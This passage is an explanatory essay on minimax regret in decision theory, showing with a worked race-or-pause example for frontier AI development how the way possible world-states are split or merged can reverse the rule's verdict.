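# How the choice of world-states changes minimax regret verdicts on racing or pausing AI

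## Regret tables for racing and pausing

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between acts when the decision maker does not know which of several situations is real and has no credible probabilities for them. For each act, the decision maker works out the largest amount by which it could fall short of the best available act, then chooses the act for which that amount is smallest. Economists have used the rule in work on medical treatment and climate policy. It also fits the dispute over whether developers of frontier artificial intelligence (AI), the most capable systems of the day, should continue at full speed or pause, because there is no run of past cases from which to estimate the odds. Continuing looks like the mistake if the systems turn out to be hard to control, but pausing does if control turns out to be easy and a rival builds them first.

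To use the rule at all, somebody has to list the possible situations, and the resulting choice can change when the list changes.

### Acts, states and regret

An *act* is an option open to the decision maker. A *state* is a way the world might be, and the decision maker does not know which state is the actual one. Leonard Savage (1972) defined a state in *The Foundations of Statistics* as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An *outcome* is what happens to the decision maker if they choose a given act in a given state.

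Savage uses the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide whether to break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The sixth egg is either good or rotten, so three acts and two states give six outcomes, from a six-egg omelet to five ruined eggs. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils the whole omelet, Savage lists four states, one for each combination of the two unknowns. Any doubt about an act's outcome thus goes into the states, and each cell of the table holds a single outcome.

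*Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is. Calculating regret involves subtracting utilities, so a step from 20 to 30 must count for as much as a step from 80 to 90. A decision table has a row for each act and a column for each state, with utilities in the cells. The states should form a *partition*, meaning they do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

The *regret* of an act in a state is the highest utility that any available act gives in that state, minus the utility of the act itself:

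regret(*a*, *s*) = max over acts *b* of U(*b*, *s*) − U(*a*, *s*)

The *maximum regret* of an act is its largest regret over all the states in the table. Minimax regret selects the act with the smallest maximum regret.

In *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, Bonanno (2021) works through a case with three acts and three states. Each outcome is a sum of money, with utility equal to the number of dollars. Each cell below shows the payoff, with the regret in brackets.

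| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Lowest payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 (0) | 10 (20) | 2 (5) | 2 | 20 |
| Second | 1 (9) | 30 (0) | 1 (6) | 1 | 9 |
| Third | 4 (6) | 18 (12) | 7 (0) | 4 | 12 |

The decision maker finds an act's regret in each state by subtracting its payoff from the best payoff in that column. In state 1 the best payoff is 10, from the first act, so the second act has a regret of 9 and the third a regret of 6. The same subtraction gives the regrets in the other two columns. The largest regrets for the three acts are 20, 9 and 12, so minimax regret selects the second act. Before calculating regrets, the decision maker can remove any *dominated* act, one that never does better than some other act and does worse in at least one state. No act is dominated here, since each is the best one in some state.

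Regret here is the difference between two utilities, not a feeling. Savage disliked the word because he found it charged with emotion and thought it suggested that the decision maker would later learn how much utility the choice had lost. Requiring that knowledge can change which act is chosen. Bonanno goes on to treat regret as a feeling, and assumes that people cannot regret an act unless they know that another would have served them better. Someone who took the first act, received $10 and learned nothing else could not tell state 1 from state 2, so the regret of 20 disappears. The first act's maximum regret falls to 5, and it becomes the choice. A government that paused AI development might likewise never learn whether the pause had been necessary, but the plain minimax regret rule would still count any shortfall.

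### Savage's rule and Wald's

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald studied *maximin*, a rule for people without probabilities. It maximises the minimum utility by choosing the act whose worst outcome is the least bad. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) traces minimax regret to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book. Savage objected that looking only at worst cases was pessimistic, and proposed looking at how far each act falls short of the best one instead.

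In Bonanno's table, the acts' lowest payoffs are 2, 1 and 4, so maximin selects the third act, while minimax regret selects the second. The rules disagree because of state 2, where the choice of act matters most. The second act earns 30 there and the first earns only 10, but no act has its lowest payoff in that state, so it doesn't affect maximin's choice.

A guessing game in Savage's book illustrates his objection to maximin. There are three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and the player must guess whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8 units, and the player may first inspect one coin for a fee of 1. Whatever the guess, the player pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. A maximin player always guesses "penny" without inspecting a coin, because the worst outcomes all occur when the odd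 coin is a penny, and a correct guess with no fee is the best possible result in that case. The tax and bonus don't affect regret, because no act can change them. A minimax regret player inspects a coin at random and guesses that the odd coin is of the other kind. That guess is wrong one time in three, so the expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or 3⅔, in every state.

No amount of evidence would make the maximin player in this game change course. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Savage made this complaint in general form in his 1951 review. He argued that Wald had failed to distinguish the loss that comes from choosing badly from an income that is merely low, and that treating loss as low income was "ultra-pessimistic".

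*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) presents maximin and minimax regret as reasonable rules for people who can list the possible states but find no probability distribution over them credible. Economists call this condition ambiguity or deep uncertainty. A decision maker with credible probabilities needs neither rule and can choose the act with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average of the act's utilities weighted by the probability of each state.

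Savage also argued for using minimax regret in group decisions, which bears on public decisions about AI. He held that an individual always has some opinion about the odds and so does not need the rule, but the members of a group have different opinions and no agreed way of ranking them. Giocoli reports that Savage recommended the rule to groups as a compromise that minimizes the "greatest violence done to anyone's opinion." The reasoning holds for any set of opinions. A member who assigns probabilities to the world-states will expect the group to sacrifice at most the probability-weighted average of the chosen act's regrets, which cannot exceed the largest of them. No member, however confident, can therefore expect the group to give up more than the maximum regret.

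Savage later stopped advocating minimax regret, and in the preface to the 1972 edition of his book he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. The book includes an example that is awkward for the rule, an even-money bet, made in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same maximum regret, so the rule leads to tossing a fair coin, although nearly everyone would have been glad to bet against obsolescence. The example shows that the rule ignores what people know about likelihoods. This is a serious fault when an opinion is strong and widely shared, but less so when informed people disagree widely, as they do about the prospects for controlling advanced AI. Even then, the rule gives a far-fetched state in the table as much weight as a likely one.

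Savage also gave a rough condition for accepting the rule. The chosen act's maximum regret should be small compared with what other serious candidates could lose in states that common sense does not treat as nearly incredible. One can then answer a critic who has inside information by pointing out that the act's regret cannot exceed a modest, known amount.

### The running example

To *race* is to keep building frontier AI at full speed, and to *pause* is to halt frontier development for a time. The decision maker is one leading developer, or the government behind it. It does not know whether alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its builders intend, is easy or hard, or whether rivals will build frontier AI or abstain. If alignment is hard, it also does not know whether there will be a *warning shot*, a serious but survivable AI incident that shows the danger before a catastrophe.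 If alignment is easy, there is no catastrophe to warn of, so there are six states in total: two with easy alignment and four with hard alignment.

Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. Both the figures and the bounded scale are assumptions. Assigning human extinction an unlimited negative utility would remove the upper limit on the regret of racing.

If alignment is easy and rivals abstain, racing brings the benefits of advanced AI soonest (100), and pausing brings the same benefits later (90). If alignment is easy and rivals build, competition reduces the benefits of racing slightly (90), while a developer that pauses loses the lead to its rivals and must accept their terms (20).

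The order reverses in the hard cases, where pausing is worth more than racing. If rivals abstain, pausing is worth 90 with or without a warning shot, because nobody is building anything dangerous and the benefits are only delayed. Racing is then worth 60 if an incident does real damage but exposes the danger in time, and 0 if catastrophe comes without warning. If rivals build and a warning comes, racing is worth 40, because the incident is harder to contain when several developers are competing. Pausing is worth 70, because the incident stops the rivals, though the pausing side shares in the damage. If rivals build and no warning comes, racing is worth 0 because it again ends in catastrophe, while pausing is worth 30 because there is some chance that a slower field avoids it.

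| | Easy, rivals abstain | Easy, rivals build | Hard, rivals abstain, warning | Hard, rivals abstain, no warning | Hard, rivals build, warning | Hard, rivals build, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of racing | 100 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Utility of pausing | 90 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Regret of racing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Regret of pausing | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
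| Gap (racing minus pausing) | +10 | +70 | −30 | −90 | −30 | −30 |

Neither act dominates the other. Racing's maximum regret is 90, which occurs when alignment is hard, rivals abstain and no warning comes. Pausing's maximum regret is 70, which occurs when alignment is easy and rivals build. Pausing is therefore the minimax regret choice. It is also the maximin choice in this case, since its lowest utility is 20 and racing's is 0.

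The table meets Savage's condition poorly, because a maximum regret of 70 is not small compared with one of 90. Someone who thinks it likely that alignment is easy and rivals will build could fairly object that the "safe" choice risks a loss of 70 points out of 100.

### The two-act shortcut

With only two acts there is a quicker way to the verdict, through the last row of the table. The *gap* in a state is the utility of racing minus the utility of pausing. Where the gap is positive, racing is the better act and has no regret, and the regret of pausing equals the gap. Where the gap is negative, pausing has no regret, and the regret of racing equals the gap with its sign reversed. So when each act is better somewhere, the maximum regret of pausing is the highest gap in the table, and the maximum regret of racing is the lowest gap with its sign reversed. Racing wins when its maximum regret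 is the smaller:

−(lowest gap) < highest gap, or equivalently highest gap + lowest gap > 0

If the sum is negative, pausing wins, and if it is zero, the two acts tie. The test also works when one act dominates, because all the nonzero gaps then have the same sign, and so does the sum. In the running example, the sum is 70 − 90 = −20, so the verdict is to pause.

The other four columns do not affect the verdict. For example, racing is worth 60 when alignment is hard, rivals abstain and a warning comes, but any value from 0 to 100 would give the same verdict, because the gap in that column would stay between −90 and +10. Changing one of the two extreme columns can reverse the verdict. If pausing were worth less than 70, instead of 90, when alignment is hard, rivals abstain and no warning comes, the sum of the two extreme gaps would turn positive and the verdict would become race. Under expected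 utility, every column with a positive probability counts, and the decision maker races when the probability-weighted average of the gaps is positive.

Manski gives a similar shortcut for choosing between two treatments when the planner knows only the range of possible results for each. The planner finds each treatment's maximum regret by subtracting its lowest possible result from the other's highest, then compares the two. In the running example, racing ranges from 0 to 100 and pausing from 20 to 90, so the maximum regret is 90 − 0 = 90 for racing and 100 − 20 = 80 for pausing. Pausing still wins, but its maximum regret rises from 70 to 80 because Manski's formula allows every combination of values in the two ranges, including one that is not in the six-column table, where racing yields 100 and pausing yields 20.

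Mixtures of racing and pausing depend on the same two extreme gaps. Savage followed Wald in letting the decision maker choose at random, and Manski considers a planner who gives some patients one treatment and the rest another. Someone who raced with probability *p* would face an expected regret of 90*p* in the worst column for racing and 70(1 − *p*) in the worst column for pausing. Both equal about 39 when *p* = 7/16, or about 44 percent. Dividing patients between treatments is ordinary medical practice, but a government is unlikely to settle its AI policy by lottery, and developing at 44 percent of full speed would be a third policy with its own utilities, so the running example keeps to the two pure acts. Adding a third act can also make the shortcut fail. Gulko and Leung (2018) note in *Maximin Safety* that regrets depend on the menu of acts: adding a dominated act leaves the existing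 regrets unchanged, but adding one that is the best act in some state raises the regret of every other act in that state.

The comparison between racing and pausing depends only on the highest gap and the lowest, so adding or removing a single column can decide it. In the formal theory, the decision maker chooses the columns, which are the possible states of the world, before the calculation begins. Dominitz and Manski observe that even with the acts, the utilities and the rule all held fixed, the chosen action "can vary markedly with the specified state space", and that abstract decision theory has not addressed how to specify one. They want the list of states to be realistic, neither so short that it claims knowledge nobody has nor so long that it discards credible information, but they concede that this only shifts the vagueness to the word "realistic". Manski proposes that society settle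 what counts as welfare and researchers settle the list of states. The researchers who draw up the columns for racing and pausing would then also determine which two gaps enter the comparison, and the rule does not test whether their list is right.

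## How splitting and merging states changes the worst regret

The six columns of the running example are one way to divide the possibilities. A *refinement* splits a state into finer states, and a *coarsening* merges several states into one. Both keep the same possibilities, so a coarse table and a fine table can describe the same situation. Savage called the limited domain of a decision problem a "small world". *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes specifying the states of a small world as a subjective task for the decision maker.

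Describing the states in more detail can change which act minimax regret recommends, even when the utilities in the coarse table are averages of those in the fine one. According to *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), Savage thought the level of detail makes no difference. He appealed to an ideal model that already implicitly contains every consideration the decision maker has not spelled out, so that spelling one out cannot alter the choice of act. This argument works for expected utility, provided the coarse utilities are averages of the fine ones.

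### The running example at five levels of detail

The simplest way to fill in a merged column is to average the utilities of the states being merged, using *within-state weights*, the probabilities of the finer possibilities given that the merged state is the actual one. Suppose the weights are one half for each split: alignment is easy or hard, rivals build or abstain, and, when alignment is hard, a warning shot comes or doesn't. If alignment is hard and rivals abstain, racing is worth 60 with a warning and 0 without one, so it is worth 30 in the merged column. Pausing is worth 90 either way.

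| Merged column | Utility of racing | Utility of pausing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possibilities | 60 | 62.5 | −2.5 |
| Easy | 95 | 55 | +40 |
| Hard | 25 | 70 | −45 |
| Hard, rivals abstain | 30 | 90 | −60 |
| Hard, rivals build | 20 | 50 | −30 |

With everything in one column, pausing is worth slightly more than racing, so the verdict is to pause. Splitting that column into easy and hard alignment gives gaps (racing's value minus pausing's) of +40 and −45. Racing's maximum regret is 45 and pausing's is 40, so the verdict is still to pause. Adding the rivals makes four columns, with gaps of +10, +70, −60 and −30. Racing's maximum regret is now 60 and pausing's is 70, so the verdict changes to race. Adding warning shots restores the original six columns, where racing's maximum regret is 90 and pausing's is 70, so the verdict changes back to pause.

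The analyst can use more than six states. Suppose a rival building frontier AI may be either benign or hostile. If alignment is easy, a benign rival takes some of the benefits from a developer that races but offers tolerable terms to one that pauses, so racing is worth 80 and pausing 40. A hostile rival loses outright to a developer that races and leaves nothing to one that pauses, so racing is worth 100 and pausing 0. With equal weights, racing averages 90 and pausing 20, the same utilities as in the old column. But against a hostile rival, racing is worth 100 more than pausing, so pausing's maximum regret becomes 100 and the verdict changes to race.

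| Number of columns | Latest split | Maximum regret of racing | Maximum regret of pausing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.5 | 0 | Pause |
| 2 | Easy or hard alignment | 45 | 40 | Pause |
| 4 | Rivals abstain or build | 60 | 70 | Race |
| 6 | Warning or no warning | 90 | 70 | Pause |
| 7 | Benign or hostile rival | 90 | 100 | Race |

The order of the splits also affects whether an analyst sees the verdict reverse. An analyst who introduces warning shots before rivals gets three columns: easy alignment, with a gap of +40; hard alignment with a warning, with a gap of −30; and hard alignment without a warning, with a gap of −60. The verdict is to pause, and it stays the same when the analyst adds rivals, which makes six columns. This analyst would see no reversal in going from one column to six, and might conclude that the verdict was robust.

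The expected utilities are 60 for racing and 62.5 for pausing in all of these tables if the analyst uses the same weights throughout. The philosopher Brian Skyrms describes a general version of this property in Richard Jeffrey's form of expected utility theory. Jeffrey's formula calculates the value of a proposition by averaging over the cells of a partition, weighted by their probabilities given that proposition. The formula applies to any partition, and a finer one adds terms to the sum without changing the total.

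### Why a split never lowers an act's maximum regret

Both columns of maximum regrets in the table above either rise or stay level as the number of states grows. This always happens when the merged utilities are averages. Suppose the analyst splits a state *s* into finer states *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ with weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, which add up to 1. The regret of an act *a* in the merged state is

regret(*a*, *s*) = max over *b* of Σ *w*ᵢU(*b*, *t*ᵢ) − Σ *w*ᵢU(*a*, *t*ᵢ)

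In each finer state, no act has a higher utility than the best act there. Hence

max over *b* of Σ *w*ᵢU(*b*, *t*ᵢ) ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ max over *b* of U(*b*, *t*ᵢ)

In words, the best act on average does no better than the average of the best acts. Subtracting the average utility of *a* from both sides gives

regret(*a*, *s*) ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ regret(*a*, *t*ᵢ) ≤ max over *i* of regret(*a*, *t*ᵢ)

where the last step holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. At least one of the finer states therefore has a regret for *a* as large as the merged state had. The split leaves the other columns alone, so the maximum regret of *a* over the whole table cannot fall.

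The *expected value of perfect information* is the average payoff from choosing the best act in each state, minus the payoff of the act that is best on average. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) defines it as the increase in expected monetary value from eliminating the uncertainty, which is also the most that the decision maker would pay to do so. In the one-column table, pausing is the best act on average, worth 62.5. A developer that first learned whether alignment was easy could race in the easy case for 95 and pause in the hard case for 70, an average of 82.5, so the information is worth 20. Merging the two cases lowers each act's average regret by the same 20, from 22.5 to 2.5 for racing and from 20 to 0 for pausing.

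*Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) derives the same inequality for cost minimization from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. The lowest achievable cost is a concave function of the uncertain costs, so its value at the average costs is at least as high as its average value. The two are equal only if the function is linear over the whole range of possible costs, which happens when one decision is optimal throughout.

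*Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints* (2026) illustrates the condition with an example. An uncertain quantity can be −10, −8, −2 or 4, with equal probability, and the planner must put the four values into two groups and make one decision for each group. Grouping −10, −8 and −2 together causes no loss, because one decision is optimal for all three. Pairing −10 with −8 and −2 with 4 keeps closer values together but does worse, because the decision that suits 4 raises the cost at −2 from −8 to 8, an average loss of 8 over the pair. In this example, cases can be merged without loss if they share a best decision, even if their values are far apart.

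That reassurance applies to expected cost, but under minimax regret, merging states that share a best act can still reverse the verdict. When alignment is hard and rivals abstain, pausing is the better act with or without a warning. Racing's regret is 30 with a warning and 90 without one, and merging the two states gives it their average, 60. Splitting them raises racing's worst regret across these states from 60 to 90, entirely because minimax regret uses the larger value instead of the average.

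With two acts, the gaps give a shorter proof. The gap in a merged column is the weighted average of the finer gaps, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Splitting the column can therefore only raise the table's highest gap or lower its lowest, and splitting it into states with identical utilities changes neither. Racing wins when the sum of the highest and lowest gaps is positive, so the verdict reverses when one moves further than the other by enough to change the sign of the sum. A coarse table doesn't show which gap the next split will move. Going from two columns to four raises the highest gap by 30 and lowers the lowest by 15, so the sum goes from −5 to +10. Going from four to six lowers the lowest gap by another 30 and leaves the highest unchanged, which brings the sum to −20.

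### Other ways to merge states

Averaging requires probabilities for the finer possibilities, which a decision maker who uses minimax regret for lack of probabilities may not have. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews rules for cases where the evidence points to a set of states without dividing the probability among them. It also considers tables whose states are so coarse that an act has several possible outcomes in a single state. A pessimistic decision maker values an act at its lowest utility within the set, and an optimistic one at its highest.

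The table below shows the results of applying these rules to the running example. Each cell lists the maximum regret of racing, the maximum regret of pausing, and the verdict.

| Merging rule | 1 column | 2 columns | 4 columns | 6 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2.5, 0: pause | 45, 40: pause | 60, 70: race | 90, 70: pause |
| Lowest utility | 20, 0: pause | 30, 70: race | 90, 70: pause | 90, 70: pause |
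| Highest utility | 0, 10: race | 30, 10: pause | 30, 70: race | 90, 70: pause |
| Largest regret | 90, 70: pause | 90, 70: pause | 90, 70: pause | 90, 70: pause |

In the two-column table, using each act's lowest utility instead of its average changes the verdict from pause to race. If alignment is easy, racing is worth at least 90 and pausing at least 20. If alignment is hard, racing is worth at least 0 and pausing at least 30. Racing's utility minus pausing's is therefore +70 in the first case and −30 in the second, so racing has the smaller worst regret. In the four-column table, using the lowest utilities changes the verdict from race to pause, because the gap becomes −90 when alignment is hard and rivals abstain. That gap does not appear in the two-column table because pausing's lowest utility under hard alignment, 30, comes from a case in which rivals build, so the merged column compares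 racing and pausing in different circumstances.

Splitting a state cannot lower an act's maximum regret under the lowest-utility rule either. Let *t* be the finer state in which the act does worst. The merged column gives the act the same utility as in *t*, and gives every other act a utility no higher than in *t*. The act's regret is therefore no higher in the merged column than in *t*. A similar argument works when the merged column uses the highest utilities, with *t* as the finer state that contains the highest utility of any act.

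Another option is to average regrets instead of utilities. Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems*, study route-finding and similar problems whose costs vary between scenarios. Minimax regret is hard to compute when there are many scenarios, so a common shortcut is to average the costs across scenarios. In their four-scenario example, the best route has a maximum regret of 1. When they average the costs of the first two scenarios and of the last two, a different route becomes optimal. Its maximum regret also appears to be 1, but is actually 4.

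To correct this, they compare each route's average cost with the average of the best costs in the original scenarios, which is the same as averaging the regrets. If they merge the scenarios in pairs, the chosen route's maximum regret across the original scenarios is at most twice the smallest possible, and with groups of four it is at most four times. This bound limits how much regret merging can add, but merging can still change which option is chosen. In the running example, the four-column table favors racing and the six-column table favors pausing, even though racing's maximum regret of 90 in the six-column table is less than twice pausing's 70.

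Averaging regrets and averaging utilities can give opposite verdicts on the same columns. Suppose an analyst lists only two states, "rivals abstain" and "rivals build", and merges all differences in alignment and warnings into them.

| | Rivals abstain | Rivals build | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility of racing | 65 | 55 | 25 |
| Average utility of pausing | 90 | 35 | 20 |
| Average regret of racing | 30 | 15 | 30 |
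| Average regret of pausing | 5 | 35 | 35 |

Minimax regret favors pausing if analysts average the utilities and racing if they average the regrets. Averaging the regrets makes the regrets in each column higher by the value of learning whether alignment is easy, which is 5 if rivals abstain and 15 if they build. The larger increase falls in the column where pausing has its highest regret. Readers therefore can't work out the verdict from the columns and weights unless the analyst also reports which quantity was averaged.

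If the analyst merges states by giving each act its largest regret in any of them, the grouping doesn't affect the verdict. An act's largest regret across the merged columns always equals its maximum regret in the fine table, so the verdict in the running example is to pause whether the table has one column or six. Anderson and Zachary (2022) use a similar step in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, in a proof about grouped scenarios, where the worst case for the whole problem is the worst case in the worst group.

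However, this works only relative to the finest states listed. Once the analyst splits the state where the rival builds into one with a benign rival and one with a hostile rival, pausing's maximum regret becomes 100 and the verdict becomes race at every level of grouping. The analyst also needs all the fine regrets before merging any states, so the coarse table is easier to read but saves the analyst no judgments about the states.

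### The probabilities inside a column

The averaged tables depend on probabilities, which minimax regret itself does not use. Let *q* be the probability that no warning comes, given that alignment is hard. In the four-column table, if rivals abstain, racing is worth 60(1 − *q*) and pausing is worth 90, so the regret of racing is 30 + 60*q*. If rivals build, the regret of racing is 30 for every value of *q*, because the absence of a warning lowers the utility of both acts by 40. Racing's maximum regret is therefore 30 + 60*q*, compared with 70 for pausing. The two are equal at *q* = 2/3, so the four-column verdict is to race when *q* is below 2/3 and to pause when it is above.

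The six-column table does not include *q*, so its verdict is the same whether the chance of no warning is 99 percent or 1 percent. Someone with good evidence that warnings are very likely could fairly object that this table leaves that evidence out, while someone without such evidence could object that the four-column table relies on it.

The one-column table depends on more of these weights. If *e* is the probability of easy alignment and the other weights stay at one half, the gap is 40*e* − 45(1 − *e*), which is positive when *e* exceeds 9/17, or about 53 percent. Raising *e* from one half by three percentage points therefore changes the verdict from pause to race. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a choice that is similarly sensitive to the odds. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs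 and broken either one or ten of them. It can carry on, go back for new ones, or stop and check. Checking has the highest expected utility if the two cases are equally likely, but going back is best if ten broken cupcakes has a probability of 51 percent, and carrying on is best if one broken cupcake does. Halpern and Leung ask why any of these should be the right choice when the robot has no idea of the odds.

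Even the six-column table has hidden weights, because its utilities of 90 and 20 for easy alignment with building rivals are averages over benign and hostile rivals. If the probability that a rival is hostile were *h* instead of one half, pausing's regret in that column would be 40 + 60*h*. Once *h* passed 5/6, this would exceed racing's maximum regret of 90, and the six-column verdict would become race. The number 20 thus combines a judgment about outcomes with one about probabilities, though an analyst who never considered the rival's character would take it for a judgment of utility alone.

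In some problems, the weights inside a state are well founded. Stoye (2011) analyzes decision makers who face several possible models of the world, each of which generates objective probabilities, but who have no probabilities for the models themselves. They can use expected utility inside each model and a rule such as minimax regret across models. Savage's game with the pennies and dimes is such a case, because the composition of the three coins fixes the chance of drawing the odd one. Nothing comparable fixes the chance of a warning shot if alignment is hard. An analyst who leaves warnings out of the columns has to assign a number to that chance, which may be no easier to defend than a probability that alignment is hard.

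### Regret over a set of priors

A *prior* is a probability distribution over the states that the decision maker holds before learning anything further. Someone who cannot settle on one prior may be able to rule out some of them and work with the set that remains. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, define an act's maximum expected regret over a set of priors 𝒫 as

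max over Pr in 𝒫 of Σ Pr(*s*) regret(*a*, *s*)

(They write a supremum, which equals the maximum when the set has a largest value.) *Minimax expected regret* is the rule of choosing the act that minimizes this quantity.

If the set contains a single prior, the rule ranks acts the same way as expected utility, because an act's expected regret is a constant minus its expected utility. The constant is the expected utility of choosing the best act in every state. If the set contains every prior, the worst prior for an act puts all the probability on the state where its regret is largest, so the rule becomes ordinary minimax regret.

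A partition with fixed within-state weights corresponds to a set of priors between these extremes. The weights fix the relative probabilities of the possibilities inside each column, but the columns can have any probabilities. Anderson and Zachary show how to express such restrictions as linear constraints. For example, a planner can make one scenario exactly twice as likely as another by requiring both *p*₁ ≤ 2*p*₂ and 2*p*₂ ≤ *p*₁. In the four-column table, the corresponding constraints make a warning exactly as likely as no warning, whatever the rivals choose, and leave the probabilities of the rivals' choices open.

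To see the correspondence for averaged utilities, let *v*ₛ be the probability of column *s*. The expected utility that the decision maker gives up by choosing *a* instead of *b* is

Σ *v*ₛ[U(*b*, *s*) − U(*a*, *s*)] ≤ Σ *v*ₛ regret(*a*, *s*) ≤ max over *s* of regret(*a*, *s*)

The bound holds with equality when *v* puts all the probability on the column where *a* has its largest regret and *b* is the best act in that column. So an act's maximum regret in an averaged table equals the largest amount by which another act's expected utility exceeds its own, across all priors in the corresponding set.

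If all the possibilities are merged into one column, their relative probabilities are all fixed, so the set contains a single prior and minimax regret is the same as maximizing expected utility. Each split leaves at least one more ratio unfixed and enlarges the set, until at the finest partition no ratio is fixed and the decision maker is in complete ignorance about the listed possibilities. The larger set still contains all the old priors and may include one that is worse for an act, so a split can raise the act's maximum regret but cannot lower it. Choosing how finely to divide the states therefore also means choosing how much probabilistic information to use.

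Halpern and Leung define expected regret slightly differently, by calculating the regret in each individual state before averaging. Their expected regret matches the table with averaged regrets, but it matches the table with averaged utilities only if one act is best in every state merged into a given column. The two- and four-column tables in the running example meet this condition, since racing is better in every easy case and pausing is better in every hard one. The table that lists only the rivals' choices does not meet it, so the two versions of the rule disagree there.

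A set of priors can also represent information that no partition can. In *Choice Structures in Games*, Galeazzi and Marti (2023) consider a player, Ida, who must choose without knowing whether her opponent will play left or right.

| Ida's act | Payoff if left | Payoff if right | Maximum expected regret, all priors | Maximum expected regret, right at least 25% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
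| m | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 |

If Ida allows every prior, u and m tie. If she is sure only that "right" has a probability of at least 25 percent, u, m and c all tie. Merging left and right would commit her to one prior, and keeping them apart would allow every prior, so neither table represents what she believes.

The same kind of information can change the verdict on AI development. In the table with only easy and hard alignment, suppose the decision maker is confident that easy alignment has a probability of at least 25 percent, but cannot say more. Racing's maximum expected regret falls from 45 to 33.75, which is three quarters of 45. Pausing's stays at 40, so the verdict changes from pause to race even though the columns are the same.

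### The tie at the limit

Splitting states can continue until minimax regret no longer separates the acts. Values run from 0 to 100, so no regret can exceed 100. Pausing already has a regret of 100 in the column with the hostile rival, and one more split gives racing the same worst regret. In the state where alignment is hard, rivals build and no warning comes, pausing is worth 30. Suppose this value reflects a 30 percent chance that a slower field avoids catastrophe, with pausing worth 100 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Racing is worth 0 in both cases. Splitting the state into these two cases leaves each act's average value unchanged, but racing now has a regret of 100 in the column where the slower field succeeds.

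Both acts now have a maximum regret of 100, so they tie under the rule. Splitting states further cannot break the tie, because it cannot lower a maximum regret or raise one above 100. The same tie occurs in any problem on this scale once each act has a state where it scores 0 and the other scores 100, however improbable those states are. Ties can also occur at lower levels of regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) includes an example in which two acts share the lowest maximum regret, and the rule accepts both.

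If the decision maker can choose at random, the rule leads to a fair coin toss, as in Savage's bet on car engines, and the maximum expected regret falls to 50.

If the utility scale has no limit, regret has no maximum at which the two acts must tie, and further splits could keep reversing the verdict. On the bounded scale, a coarser table avoids the tie only because averaging keeps at least one act's worst regret below 100. If a fine enough description includes a state where racing is a total loss and pausing gives a perfect result, and another where the reverse is true, then any verdict to race or to pause from a coarser averaged table depends on the weights used to average within states. An analyst who wants minimax regret to choose between the acts has to stop splitting before they tie, and the rule does not determine where to stop.

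## Duplicate states and the search for a correct partition

An analyst can split a column without changing any of its utilities. The state in which alignment is easy and rivals build could become three columns, according to whether next winter in Norway is mild, average or harsh. Racing is worth 90 and pausing 20 in all three, so the new columns are duplicates and don't affect the minimax regret verdict. The splits that reversed the verdict between racing and pausing separated cases where the acts have different utilities. A defense of minimax regret against the charge that its columns are arbitrary may cover only duplicates.

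### Copying a column

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), John Milnor used axioms to study rules for choosing when the opponent is nature. Under one of these axioms, *column duplication*, adding a column identical to one already in the table should not change how the acts rank. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, explain it as requiring preferences to stay the same when someone describes the states in more detail without changing any outcome. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this axiom captures complete ignorance better than any of the others he lists. Someone with no idea how likely a state is has no reason to rank the acts differently when that state is split into several.

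Minimax regret satisfies the axiom. The best utility in a duplicate column is the same as in the original, so every act has the same regret in both. Adding the duplicate therefore doesn't change any act's maximum regret, and the verdict is still to pause when the table has three Norwegian winters.

The *Laplace rule* violates it. This rule assigns equal probability to every state for which the decision maker has no probability, then selects the act with the highest expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, illustrates the problem with two tables, one of which repeats a column of the other. The last two columns below give the equal-weight averages and the maximum regrets.

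| | State 1 | State 2 | Copy of state 2 | Average | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option, two states | 8 | 2 | | 5 | 5 |
| Second option, two states | 1 | 7 | | 4 | 7 |
| First option, three states | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Second option, three states | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Under the Laplace rule, copying state 2 raises its total probability from one half to two thirds, which changes the choice from the first option to the second. Minimax regret selects the first option with or without the copy.

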